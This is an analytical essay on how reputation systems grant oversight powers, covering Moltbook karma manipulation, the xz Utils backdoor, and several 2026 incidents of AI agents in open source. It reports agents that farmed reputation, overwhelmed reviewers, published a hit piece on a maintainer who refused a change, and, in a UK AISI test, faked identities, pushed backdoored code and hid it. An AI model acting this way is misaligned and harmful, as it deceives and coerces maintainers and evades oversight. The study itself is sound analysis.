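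The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. Price and colleagues point out that latecomers had less time to collect votes, and that the site may have promoted some early accounts. They don't claim that early popularity caused later popularity.

Many of these upvotes probably did not reflect real opinions. One post had 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw posting or commenting. In the later and far larger dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues, no post had more than 7,858. Moltbook most likely deleted or recalculated votes between the two datasets.

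Karma, the score on an agent's profile, was just as lopsided. Zerhoudi and colleagues give its Gini coefficient as 0.935 in some places and 0.966 in others. The median account had 1 point, while the leading account had about 235,000 points and four posts. npow, in *The Lobster Tank*, an independent analysis of data up to 20 February, identifies the leader as agent_smith and compares its karma with the upvotes on its posts:

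| Account | Karma | Upvotes on its posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agent_smith | 235,871 | 53 |
| chandog | 110,119 | 184 |
| donaldtrump | 104,495 | 0 |
| eudaemon_0 | 8,308 | 8,022 |
| Ronin | 4,234 | 4,560 |

For accounts such as eudaemon_0 and Ronin, karma roughly matched the votes their posts received, as intended. Among the accounts with the most karma, the two no longer matched. npow found 39 accounts named agent_smith or a numbered variant, with 273,606 points between them, and suspects that they exploited a race condition, a flaw in which several requests arrive so close together that each passes a check before the software has recorded the others. This can let the same voter be counted many times.

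Another account tried to manipulate the voting agents by hiding instructions to upvote in 1,883 posts. Those posts averaged 0.2 upvotes, compared with 3.8 across the site. This suggests the agents were harder to manipulate than the vote counter, although most of them may never have read the posts.

Scores could also fall sharply. Wiz's published record for an account called KingMolt shows 502,223 karma and 18 followers, while npow's data shows 45,749 karma. If Moltbook had let members with 100,000 karma delete other people's posts, KingMolt would have qualified at the time of Wiz's record but not at the time of npow's, for reasons that had little to do with its conduct.

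*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) judges karma more favourably. It finds a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and calls karma a robust indicator of trust among agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the same correlation at 0.001. Including or excluding a few accounts with scores thousands of times larger than the rest can change a correlation by that much. Even a correlation of 0.43 would leave more than 80% of the variation in follower counts unexplained, and an agent can have many followers without being trustworthy.

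### Do 21 accounts hold 71% of the karma?

The blog post *21 Accounts Own 71% of All Reputation on a Platform* gives a more dramatic figure. In its data from 3 April 2026, 21 accounts hold 619,765 of the 868,698 karma it counts on Moltbook. Those totals give 71%, and the largest scores agree with npow's to within a few points.

The post's karma total looks far too small. It lists eudaemon_0 with 760 karma, although npow had already found 8,308 in February, and it also undercounts Fred, another ordinary account. Zerhoudi and colleagues report an average of 29 points across 108,490 profiles, or about 3.1 million in total. The 21 accounts would hold about a fifth of that total.

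That is still a very large share for 21 accounts out of more than 100,000. But the remaining four-fifths could include a lot of karma that agents earned from ordinary upvotes, which the 71% figure would not show.

### What the votes measured

Moltbook's ordinary votes were also a poor guide to quality. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between a post's length and its upvotes (0.063), and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Downvotes were less than 1% as common as upvotes, so readers could hardly use votes to spot bad posts. npow found that posts of more than 2,000 characters averaged 6.9 upvotes, against 1.5 for those under 50. Both results can be true, because a modest difference in averages barely affects the correlation when upvotes vary hugely between individual posts.

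The agents' instructions explain some of this. Moltbook's documentation encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but they mostly ignored this until upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist they downloaded every half hour. An operator who edits such a checklist can change how thousands of agents vote, even if the posts they read stay the same. A registry that tied each rating to a payment would at least make those votes cost money.

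| Community | Who votes | What a vote mostly reflected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Overflow | Programmers reading the answer | Whether the answer worked or looked correct |
| Change My View | The person whose view is under challenge, and other readers | Whether the argument persuaded them |
| Moltbook | Agents, scripts and the people running them | Visibility, early arrival and flaws in the software |

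Of these, Stack Overflow's votes are the most likely to predict good judgement in using power over others. Someone who has answered 500 questions about Python can probably recognise a new question that repeats an old one, and closing duplicates is a large part of what members with 3,000 points do. Votes are a weaker guide when a member wants to delete an unpopular answer, and weaker still when a moderator has to decide whether a stranger used AI. The 2023 dispute was about that last kind of decision, and neither side could use years of upvotes for code to show that it was right.

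Skill at persuasion is a more doubtful qualification for a moderator. Moderators need to explain their decisions, and a member with many deltas may do that well, but may also be good at defending bad decisions. The Zurich accounts earned praise while lying about who they were. If Moltbook had given authority to the account with the most karma, agent_smith would have been in charge.

Even experienced moderators find some cases hard to decide. *The Gray Area* (2026) examines five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities, focusing on cases where moderators disagreed. Those cases were intrinsically harder to decide, and the AI models in the study did worse on them than on undisputed ones. Votes on the three sites discussed here did not record how members would decide such cases. A community could test this directly by asking candidates, whether people or agents, to decide old disputes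 and explain their reasons.

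## Merged code as a credential: xz Utils and Kai Gritun

Open-source software projects already judge candidates by their work. Anyone can read the code and propose a change, usually through a pull request. A maintainer reviews the change, may ask for corrections, and then merges or rejects it. A contributor whose changes keep passing review may eventually get commit rights, which let them change the code without asking, and may later get release rights, which let them publish the version that people install.

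Commit rights, which let someone accept or undo other people's work, are an oversight power. So are release rights, since whoever holds them decides what runs on the computers of people who have never heard of the project. Small projects rarely set a threshold for granting either. An existing maintainer decides when a contributor is ready, often after months of working together, and can consider things that a score leaves out, such as how the contributor takes criticism. This makes the decision harder to game than a vote count, but it also makes it depend on the state of one person, who may be exhausted and glad of any help.

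### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. In 2021 its maintainer was Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer who had designed the file format with others in the 2000s. That October, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him patches. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs what followed from emails and the project's records.

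| Date | Step | Months since first patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch | 0 |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges Jia Tan's work for the first time | 3 |
| 22 April 2022 | Another account complains that Collin is too slow | 6 |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer" | 8 |
| 28 October 2022 | Jia Tan joins the project's group on GitHub | 12 |
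| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly | 14 |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release | 17 |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the hidden backdoor code | 28 |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes the first release with the backdoor | 28 |
| 29 March 2024 | A developer warns the public | 29 |

Jia Tan took 14 months to get commit rights and waited almost 14 more before misusing them, so a one-year trial period for new maintainers would have ended without an incident.

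Nobody knows how many hours this took. If it took half of one programmer's working time for 28 months, the labor would have cost about $73,000 at the earlier example's rate of $30 an hour. That might have seemed cheap to someone who wanted secret access to servers around the world.

Other accounts pressed Collin to move faster. In April 2022, one named Jigar Kumar complained that Jia Tan's patch was making no progress, although Collin had merged four others. In June, Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest or didn't care. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. An account named Dennis Ens expressed sympathy, told Collin that "the community desires more", and suggested he hand over part of the work.

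Cox thinks these accounts were probably fakes. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. If Cox is right, this was a Sybil attack aimed at one person. The fake accounts only had to make a few complaints look like the impatience of a whole community, since there was no vote to win.

It is less clear how much the pressure mattered. Collin had already written on 19 May that Jia Tan might get a bigger role, and by then the timeline shows only one complaint from Kumar and a polite question from Ens. Jia Tan's help was a good reason to share the work even without the pressure.

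In *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, a post on a mailing list of Debian, a large Linux distribution, Lucas (2024) quoted Russ Allbery's view that Collin had done exactly what people advise overloaded maintainers to do by looking for a co-maintainer and not holding up work just because he lacked the time to check every detail. Allbery added that many maintainers refuse to share control because they fear this outcome, so would-be helpers are left to start a separate copy of the project.

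### Two years of mostly good code

After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's changes one at a time and published his notes on the website of Tukaani, the project that produces xz. He marked most of them "OK". Some had ordinary faults, including a memory leak in a test and a bug that went unnoticed for months. Jia Tan also kept asking for additions that Collin considered useless, and Collin eventually gave in. He found nothing technically wrong with them.

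In February 2024, Jia Tan's account added both the backdoor and a substantial change to how xz decompresses files. Jia Tan had written the decompression change at Collin's request, and Collin still calls it good. A more accurate measure of coding skill would therefore not have made Jia Tan look less suitable.

Collin dates the first preparation for the backdoor to January 2024. Cox points to a possible earlier step in June 2023, when an account named Hans Jansen sent patches that let xz choose the fastest version of a function as it starts up. The backdoor later used that mechanism. Cox acknowledges that the patches could have been an innocent improvement, but Jansen returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the compromised version.

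Even careful review missed a stray full stop in a change from late February. It disabled a test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can access. The project's records list Collin as the committer. Cox considered whether someone had forged Collin's name, but Collin later found no sign of forged commits, so he probably approved the change without seeing the full stop.

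The notes also show that a project's history can be an unreliable record of who wrote what. Git, the program that most projects use to track changes, accepts whatever author name the person making the commit enters. Collin and Jia Tan sometimes agreed to commit work under each other's names, and Collin wrote nearly all of one file that entered the project in a commit by Jia Tan. They had ordinary reasons, but anyone can enter a false author name to give an account a history it didn't earn.

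### How the backdoor worked, and who noticed

The attack used both of the powers that Jia Tan had gained:

1. With commit rights, Jia Tan added the malicious code to the project disguised as compressed files for testing. Projects like xz need deliberately broken files to test against, and reviewers can't read them as they would read code.
2. With release rights, Jia Tan published an archive containing an altered build script. The alteration was not in the public repository.
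3. When a distribution such as Debian built its xz package from that archive, the script extracted the code from the test files and put it into xz's library, liblzma.
4. On several distributions, the program that accepts remote logins loads liblzma indirectly. The malicious code replaced a function that this program uses to check login keys, so that the attacker could run commands on the machine without logging in.

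The second step was essential. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, wrote in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024) that the test files are harmless without the trigger, which never entered the repository. Reading every line of the repository would therefore not have revealed a working backdoor.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor because his logins had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself. Freund stressed that he was not a security researcher.

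His warning came 34 days after the first compromised release, when distributions had adopted it mostly in test versions. By then Jia Tan was using the title of maintainer to press Fedora and Ubuntu, two other Linux distributions, to take the new version. On 20 March, Collin had proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel.

The damage would have been harder to repair if Collin had handed over everything. Jia Tan controlled only what was on the code-hosting site GitHub. Collin alone held the project's main website and its original code server, so he could move the project back there when GitHub suspended both their accounts. GitHub restored Collin's account on 2 April, and he published clean releases on 29 May.

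### Kai Gritun's hundred pull requests

An account named Kai Gritun joined GitHub on 1 February 2026. Within about two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects, and 22 projects had accepted 23 commits from it, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). The figures come from Socket, which sells security tools to developers and so has an interest in such stories. The account had also emailed a Socket developer, Nolan Lawson, offering to work on PouchDB, a database he maintains.

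In the email, the sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" as a reference. That conflicts with Socket's figures, because if 22 projects accepted 23 commits between them, none can have accepted more than two. Either Socket missed some of the agent's work or the agent exaggerated its record.

CSO Online names the programming tools Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn among the projects that had accepted or were considering the agent's changes. Anyone can confirm the Unicorn merge from its public discussion. The plugin checks JavaScript code for bad practices, and one of its rules recommended a rewrite that would break some programs. The agent's pull request, *fix(prefer-spread): skip TypedArray and ArrayBuffer constructor calls* (kaigritun, 2026), fixed this in the simplest cases and listed those the rule would still get wrong.

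The project's owner noticed that the agent had mistakenly included two kinds of data that didn't belong and had written out a list that the project already kept elsewhere. The agent corrected both mistakes on 8 February. The new version passed all 18 automatic checks, and the owner merged it two days later, when the account was nine days old. On 14 February another developer commented that the author was an AI agent and that the episode reminded them of xz.

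Neither the pull request nor the account's GitHub profile had disclosed this, and Lawson knew only because of the email. The agent also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, and Socket concluded that it was farming reputation to attract customers. Human freelancers also use their merged work to find clients, but a client who finds a freelancer through GitHub normally assumes that a person did the work.

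Socket acknowledged that the agent had improved open source software. CSO Online describes the agent's activity as non-malicious, and no project appears to have given it commit rights.

Socket claims more broadly that an agent can now build in days the kind of reputation that took Jia Tan years. The figures support a narrower claim, because Kai Gritun had roughly one accepted commit per project, and few maintainers would hand over a project in return for a single fix. Jia Tan, by contrast, had spent months helping one maintainer with whatever he needed.

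An operator who wants control of any one project, no matter which, could still benefit from spreading contributions across many. Suppose that each project that accepts an agent's first patch has a 1% chance of eventually giving it commit rights. With 22 such projects, the chance of getting commit rights to at least one is about 20%. Five agents, each with patches accepted by 22 projects, would raise it to 67%. The 1% is invented, and the agents would have to keep contributing for months, but they can work on all the projects at the same time, whereas Jia Tan's method took more than two years for one project.

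Agents are already submitting far more pull requests than Kai Gritun's seven or so a day. Effect's *Astra vs. The Boys* describes how the developer Kit Langton set an agent a target of 99 pull requests a day for Effect, a programming library. The project received 207 in three days and used up its allowance of computing time on GitHub, though its maintainers knew whose agents they were dealing with.

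### Credit without interest in the project

People were padding their GitHub records before agents made it easy. In June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, warned maintainers about accounts that approved or commented on old, closed pull requests. An outsider's approval of a finished change doesn't affect the code, but it can make the account look involved in a well-known project. Pursell (2024) advised maintainers to lock old discussions and report the accounts in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*. The foundation didn't know whether anyone had used such a record in an attack.

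GitHub stars are even easier to collect. A star is a public bookmark that anyone with an account can add to a project without a maintainer's consent. Like Moltbook's karma, a high star count can therefore come from one person with many accounts.

Some contributors have a more ordinary motive. They want a job, and recruiters look at GitHub profiles, which show a person's activity day by day. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes three pull requests from someone who had been almost inactive on the site since 2018. In each, Anthropic's model Claude had corrected spelling or grammar in code comments. Neil agreed that the corrections were right but closed all three pull requests without replying.

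Neil was guessing at the motive and admits that closing them may have been unreasonable. The choice of task made Neil suspicious, because the code contained plenty of notes marking unfinished work, and a user of the software would probably have started with one of those. Neil sees the same pattern in reports of security flaws, which traditionally credit the person who finds the flaw. The project now sometimes declines to issue a formal notice for a minor flaw, partly because each notice takes so much effort to coordinate.

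The drawback of judging contributors this way is that a newcomer who fixes a typo to learn how a project works looks just like one who wants a line on a CV. Neil's response would turn both away, even though their corrections are equally useful. Motive matters much more when a contributor later asks for commit rights, because the project then needs someone who will stay after the credit is no longer useful to them.

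### How much an accepted patch proves

A merge is good evidence that the maintainer who reviewed a change found it acceptable. Several merges are evidence that the contributor, or whatever tool the contributor uses, can produce acceptable changes. Kai Gritun also responded correctly to criticism in the Unicorn discussion, an ability that maintainers reasonably value in a colleague.

A working patch is becoming a weaker sign of effort or commitment. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes maintainers who almost never receive broken pull requests any more, but now get ones that work and don't fit their plans for the project. When a required check blocks a merge because tests are missing, an AI agent writes them. Knowing which working changes to refuse has become a larger part of a maintainer's job, and a contributor's own accepted patches are little evidence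 of that skill. A candidate could demonstrate it by reviewing other people's pull requests while a maintainer makes the final decision.

The same article recommends a legal agreement as a way to detect humans, because signing it requires a browser and a separate login, which agents handle badly. This may filter out unattended agents for a while. But an operator can sign once and leave the rest to the agent, and Jia Tan could easily have signed too.

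Eugene Neelou, who works on AI security at Wallarm, told CSO Online that projects should rely on verifiable records of where each change came from, and that banning AI contributors is not a long-term solution. Such records would have helped with part of the xz attack. If a machine had built the release directly from the public repository, Jia Tan could not have added the altered script to the archive unseen. Arch Linux, another distribution, switched to building xz from the repository the day before Freund's public warning. The disguised test files would still have passed, because the records would have correctly shown that they came from an authorised maintainer.

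An accepted patch also does not identify anyone who will be accountable for the next one. Collin worked with Jia Tan for more than two years, in public and in private messages. In February 2026, CSO Online still described the attack only as the suspected work of a nation state.

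## Hijacked accounts and pressure on reviewers: Fedora, matplotlib and a UK government test

Jia Tan worked on xz for 14 months before getting commit rights. Someone can get the benefit of a good record faster by taking over an account that already has one, or by pressuring a reviewer so much that the record stops mattering. Three incidents in 2026 each involved AI agents and one of these shortcuts.

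### A Fedora contributor's account

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to a contributor and copied in the project's other developers. The contributor's account appeared to be running an AI agent that was mishandling Fedora's bug reports. It had assigned itself dozens of reports for software it didn't maintain. It had closed others as soon as it sent a fix to the software's authors, while Fedora's users still had the bug. It had also dismissed some reports as not describing bugs, in comments that mostly repeated them.

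Closing and reassigning other people's reports are modest oversight powers, but a wrongly closed report can hide a real fault from the developer who would have fixed it until someone finds and reopens the report. Williamson reviewed everything the account had done that year. Its activity in January looked legitimate. The first suspicious change came on 7 April, and the reassignments began on 12 May, 15 days before he wrote.

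The account's holder replied the same day, saying that someone else had obtained the credentials and denying any involvement with the agent, as Borisov reported in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*. The holder claimed to have regained control and promised to mark every personally verified action with a code word. But the GitHub account that the holder now called official was an hour old, and Williamson thought the new emails did not read like the person's earlier ones. He saw three possibilities:

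- The holder was telling the truth and was back in control.
- The holder had been running the agent all along, and nobody had stolen anything.
- The emails came from an attacker who still controlled the holder's email and other accounts.

Williamson did not know which was true and asked people with more security experience to help. He had found nothing outright malicious in the agent's work. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges, according to a summary of LWN.net's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, but the motive remained unknown.

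That was a sensible response to all three possibilities, because the privileges were gone and Fedora could restore them later if the holder was honest.

### Standing that moves with the password

Fedora had trouble with authentication, which means establishing that the person using an account is its owner. A login shows only that someone has the right credentials. The code word could not settle the matter either, because the holder announced it on a public mailing list. Anyone in control of the account could have typed it, including the attacker in Williamson's third scenario. A code word works only if both sides agreed on it privately before the trouble started.

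The privileges belonged to the account, so whoever controlled the account could use them. A thief can take over an account, but a member can also sell it, lend it to a friend or let an agent use it. Williamson's second possibility was also a transfer, from a person to a program. Even a perfect login check would not have detected it, because the rightful holder would have passed.

Theft also removes the deterrent a long record is supposed to provide. Suppose a thief gets the $9,000 account from the earlier example for $50. With the same even chance of a ban, each abuse costs the thief $25 on average, while a ban costs the rightful owner $9,000. Raising the privilege threshold would make things worse, because the owner would have more to lose and the account would be more attractive to steal, while the thief's cost might stay the same.

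The account's history did contain a warning sign, since it had been quiet since January and then started doing a lot of a different kind of work. But people come back from long breaks, and many now use AI tools when they do. A change in behaviour is a good reason to ask questions, though in this case the answers came by email and were also suspect.

### How a faulty change got into the installer

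The most serious damage was to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora on a computer. The agent proposed an incorrect fix, and when a maintainer objected, it answered each objection with another long, machine-written justification. Williamson, quoted by Borisov, described the agent as eventually "overwhelming the maintainer into merging the fix". The installer team later reversed the change. Two related changes had gone out two days earlier in version 45.5, and Martin Kolman, an Anaconda maintainer, suggested withdrawing that build as a precaution.

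The stolen or borrowed reputation may have had little to do with this, because the proposals came from GitHub accounts separate from the Fedora account. A developer on the installer team said the contributor had initially looked like an eager newcomer. The team spent a lot of time on the reviews. The replies were a bit odd but plausible, and the contributor did not argue or ignore questions. The developer said the early stage of an attack like the one on xz could look very similar, but stressed that this case might not have been an attack.

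Reviewers find it hard to refuse a contributor who is polite and persistent. Most projects want contributors to respond to criticism, and Kai Gritun's prompt corrections had counted in that agent's favour. But an agent can defend a bad change indefinitely, while a human usually gives up after a few rounds because writing detailed replies is tiring.

If each long reply has a 10% chance of persuading a tired reviewer to accept a bad change, a contributor who sends three replies will succeed 27% of the time, and one who sends ten will succeed 65% of the time, even if the tenth argument is no better than the first. These percentages are made up, but the agent's advantage doesn't depend on them, because it can produce another reply for a few cents while the reviewer still has to read it, check it against the code and write an answer.

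Fedora already had a policy on AI-assisted contributions, as the Linux news site It's FOSS points out. Honest operators can learn from such a policy what the project expects, but it did little to help the installer's reviewers, who thought the author was a person. Even after the agent was discovered, Fedora could not identify its operator.

### An attack on the reviewer's own reputation

The Anaconda maintainer eventually gave in, but Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, refused an agent's change at once and then faced a different kind of pressure. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. The project was receiving so many poor AI-written contributions that it had begun to require that every new piece of code come with a human who could show that they understood the change.

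In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) noted that the agent was answering a request labelled "Good first issue". Projects use that label for easy tasks that help newcomers learn, so when an agent completes one, the project gets the code but loses the chance to train a person. Shambaugh closed the proposal under the policy.

The agent then researched him and published a long blog post attacking him by name. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh writes that the agent accused him of prejudice, speculated that he was insecure and afraid of competition, and used his past contributions to call him a hypocrite. Some details in the post were false. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned from the dispute, including that research into a contributor's history could be used as a weapon.

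The attack raised a reasonable question about whether a project should judge code on its merits and accept it from anyone. A project might well do that for small, easily tested changes. But matplotlib's maintainers also have to look after the code once it is merged, and their policy is to ask for a person who understands it and can answer for it. The agent's conduct after the refusal did not show that matplotlib could do without such a person.

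Shambaugh describes the post as an AI agent's attempt to bully its way into widely used software by damaging the reputation of someone who guards it. He worried less about human readers, who would probably ask him what had happened, than about AI systems that might find the post while checking a job application for an employer. According to a later post on The Shamblog, a journalist at Ars Technica then used AI that fabricated quotes in coverage of the incident, which added more false material to the public record.

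Shambaugh uses his real name and can't start over if somebody ruins his reputation, but the agent's operator could open another account. A community that relies on members' fear of losing their reputation will therefore restrain its named reviewers much more than the anonymous agents they review.

The post didn't persuade Shambaugh, but pressure can work on a community even when it fails on one person. If one refusal in 50 leads to an ordeal that takes ten hours, that adds an average of 12 minutes to every refusal, perhaps more than it takes to read a small change. A volunteer with an hour to spare might reasonably start leaving the agents' proposals for somebody else, or merging the harmless-looking ones to avoid a fight.

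### What the operator said

Some days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously in a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, calling the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of supervising it. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually told it to reply without asking.

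The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

The agent's personality file contained the description "scientific programming God" and instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

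He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction. The code proposal, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, because nobody can verify the operator's version of events and the operator could have sent the agent instructions throughout those 59 hours. He leaves a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

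Matplotlib could not hold the operator accountable under any of these explanations. The project could close the proposal and block the account, but it did not know who ran the agent and could not stop the same person from starting another. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record, which preserves the agent's reputation without linking it to a person.

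### Invented supporters in a government test

Five months after MJ Rathbun argued in its own name, an agent in a government test invented other people to argue for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which assesses the risks of advanced AI models, ran the test 122 times to measure how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across ten of those runs.

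Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of the model's 43 runs. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one of that model's 35 runs.

In the worst case, the agent proposed a change with hidden malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts to praise the change and sent emails under invented names to persuade the developers to accept it. A GitHub user publicly identified the malicious code. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the agent then edited its earlier work to look harmless, claimed the code had got in by accident, and arranged more endorsements, timed to look independent. It also considered starting again under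 a new identity.

The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The attack on xz also seems to have used fake supporters, but they spoke up for someone who had already done months of useful work, while the accounts in the AISI case were new and had only each other's support.

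The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the public could not have used the models in this form. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, faulty instructions also ruled out the intended solution, making the task very hard or impossible within the rules, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

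A software project therefore can't use the ten runs to estimate how often an ordinary contributor's agent would do this. The runs do show that an agent can invent a group of supporters without anyone suggesting it. A person planning the same deception would no longer have to write each supporter's messages and keep their stories consistent.

Accounts, and any standing attached to them, also passed between agents here. One agent left public messages explaining to others working on the same challenge how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. An outsider who dealt with one of those accounts twice could have been dealing with two different agents. These accounts had little reputation to pass on, but the same handover would work with accounts that had a lot.

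### Would better information have stopped the agent?

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

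After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it still attacked. Even with 16 additions, it continued in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Some of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human maintainer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In a community that mixes people and agents, many human members will leave similar traces, and an agent looking for an excuse to treat them as unreal will find many.

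Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether other models would attack outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not try. OpenAI made the GPT models, and Anthropic made the others.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
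| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The results for Anthropic's newer models look like a large improvement, and Constantin reports that Anthropic also found in its own replays that newer models began the attack far less often. However, those models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and they may have behaved well because of that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, and it might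 have acted differently on a real network.

GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles. In the replays that started with the attack on the maintainer already under way, it frequently continued the attack. A clean score can therefore be misleading. A community that judged an agent by its behavior on the agent's own projects might learn little about what it would do after taking over somebody else's.

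### What a group of supporters is worth

The agent in the AISI test was trying to create the appearance of consensus, and maintainers have good reason to take real consensus seriously. Suppose a maintainer thinks a stranger's change is equally likely to be good or bad and asks several people to review it. Each reviewer would endorse a good change 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If the first reviewer endorses the change, the chance that it is good rises to 75%. If three reviewers endorse it independently, the chance rises to 96%.

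Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a single party controls all the supporters and would have them endorse anything, good or bad.

| Endorsements, with nobody objecting | Chance the change is good if supporters are independent | Chance with a one-in-five risk of a single controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 78% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

In the last column, ten endorsements are less convincing than three. Each honest reviewer turns down one good change in ten, so ten of them would all approve a good change only about 35% of the time, while ten fake reviewers would always agree. The more supporters there are, the stronger the evidence that someone arranged their unanimity.

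The maintainer would learn more from checking whether the supporters were separate people than from hearing from more of them. Checking is difficult when every account is new and every message is fluent. Willison quotes AISI's description of one account as "masquerading as another human user", and a maintainer reading that account's comment would have had only the text to judge by.

The maintainer could also ignore the supporters and examine the code, which is how people stopped the attack in July. A member of the public who suspected the change opened it in an isolated environment for dangerous code, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI warned that several cases had been close calls that depended on people being vigilant. The Anaconda reviewers were attentive too, and the agent they were dealing with may not have been trying to deceive them about the code.

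## Webs of trust: PGP, Advogato, arXiv endorsement and Vouch

In a web of trust, members vouch for one another, and others infer whom to trust from chains of vouching. The idea is that a maintainer who can't tell whether a stranger's supporters are real people could ask somebody who has met them.

"I vouch for this person" is ambiguous because it can be a claim about identity (the account belongs to the person it names), competence (they do good work) or good faith (they mean well). In late 2023, Lasse Collin could truthfully have vouched for Jia Tan's competence, having reviewed two years of mostly good patches. He could not have vouched for Jia Tan's identity, and if he had vouched for their good faith, he would have been sincere but wrong. A project that treated his vouch for competence as a vouch for identity or good faith would have let in an attacker.

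A statement about an AI agent's identity is useful only if it names the operator. A statement about the agent's good faith has to cover both how the model behaves and what the operator will tell it to do later, which a colleague who has only seen the agent's code can't know.

The table shows what a vouch means in four systems.

| System | What the voucher states | What the vouch allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
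| PGP | This key belongs to the person named in it | Other people's software accepts the key |
| Advogato | This person has reached a certain level as a free-software developer | Posting articles and replies |
| arXiv | This person's work belongs in this subject | Submitting papers in that subject |
| Vouch | Whatever the project decides, often just good faith | Opening pull requests |

### How PGP users sign keys

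Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. Each user publishes a key that other people use to encrypt messages to them. But anyone can create a key and label it with someone else's name, and people who use that key are encrypting their messages to an impostor.

PGP users guard against this by signing each other's keys. A signature certifies that a key belongs to the person named in it, according to Netzschleuder's *pgp_strong*, a dataset of such signatures. People used to hold key-signing parties, where they checked each other's passports and compared fingerprints, short codes that identify a key.

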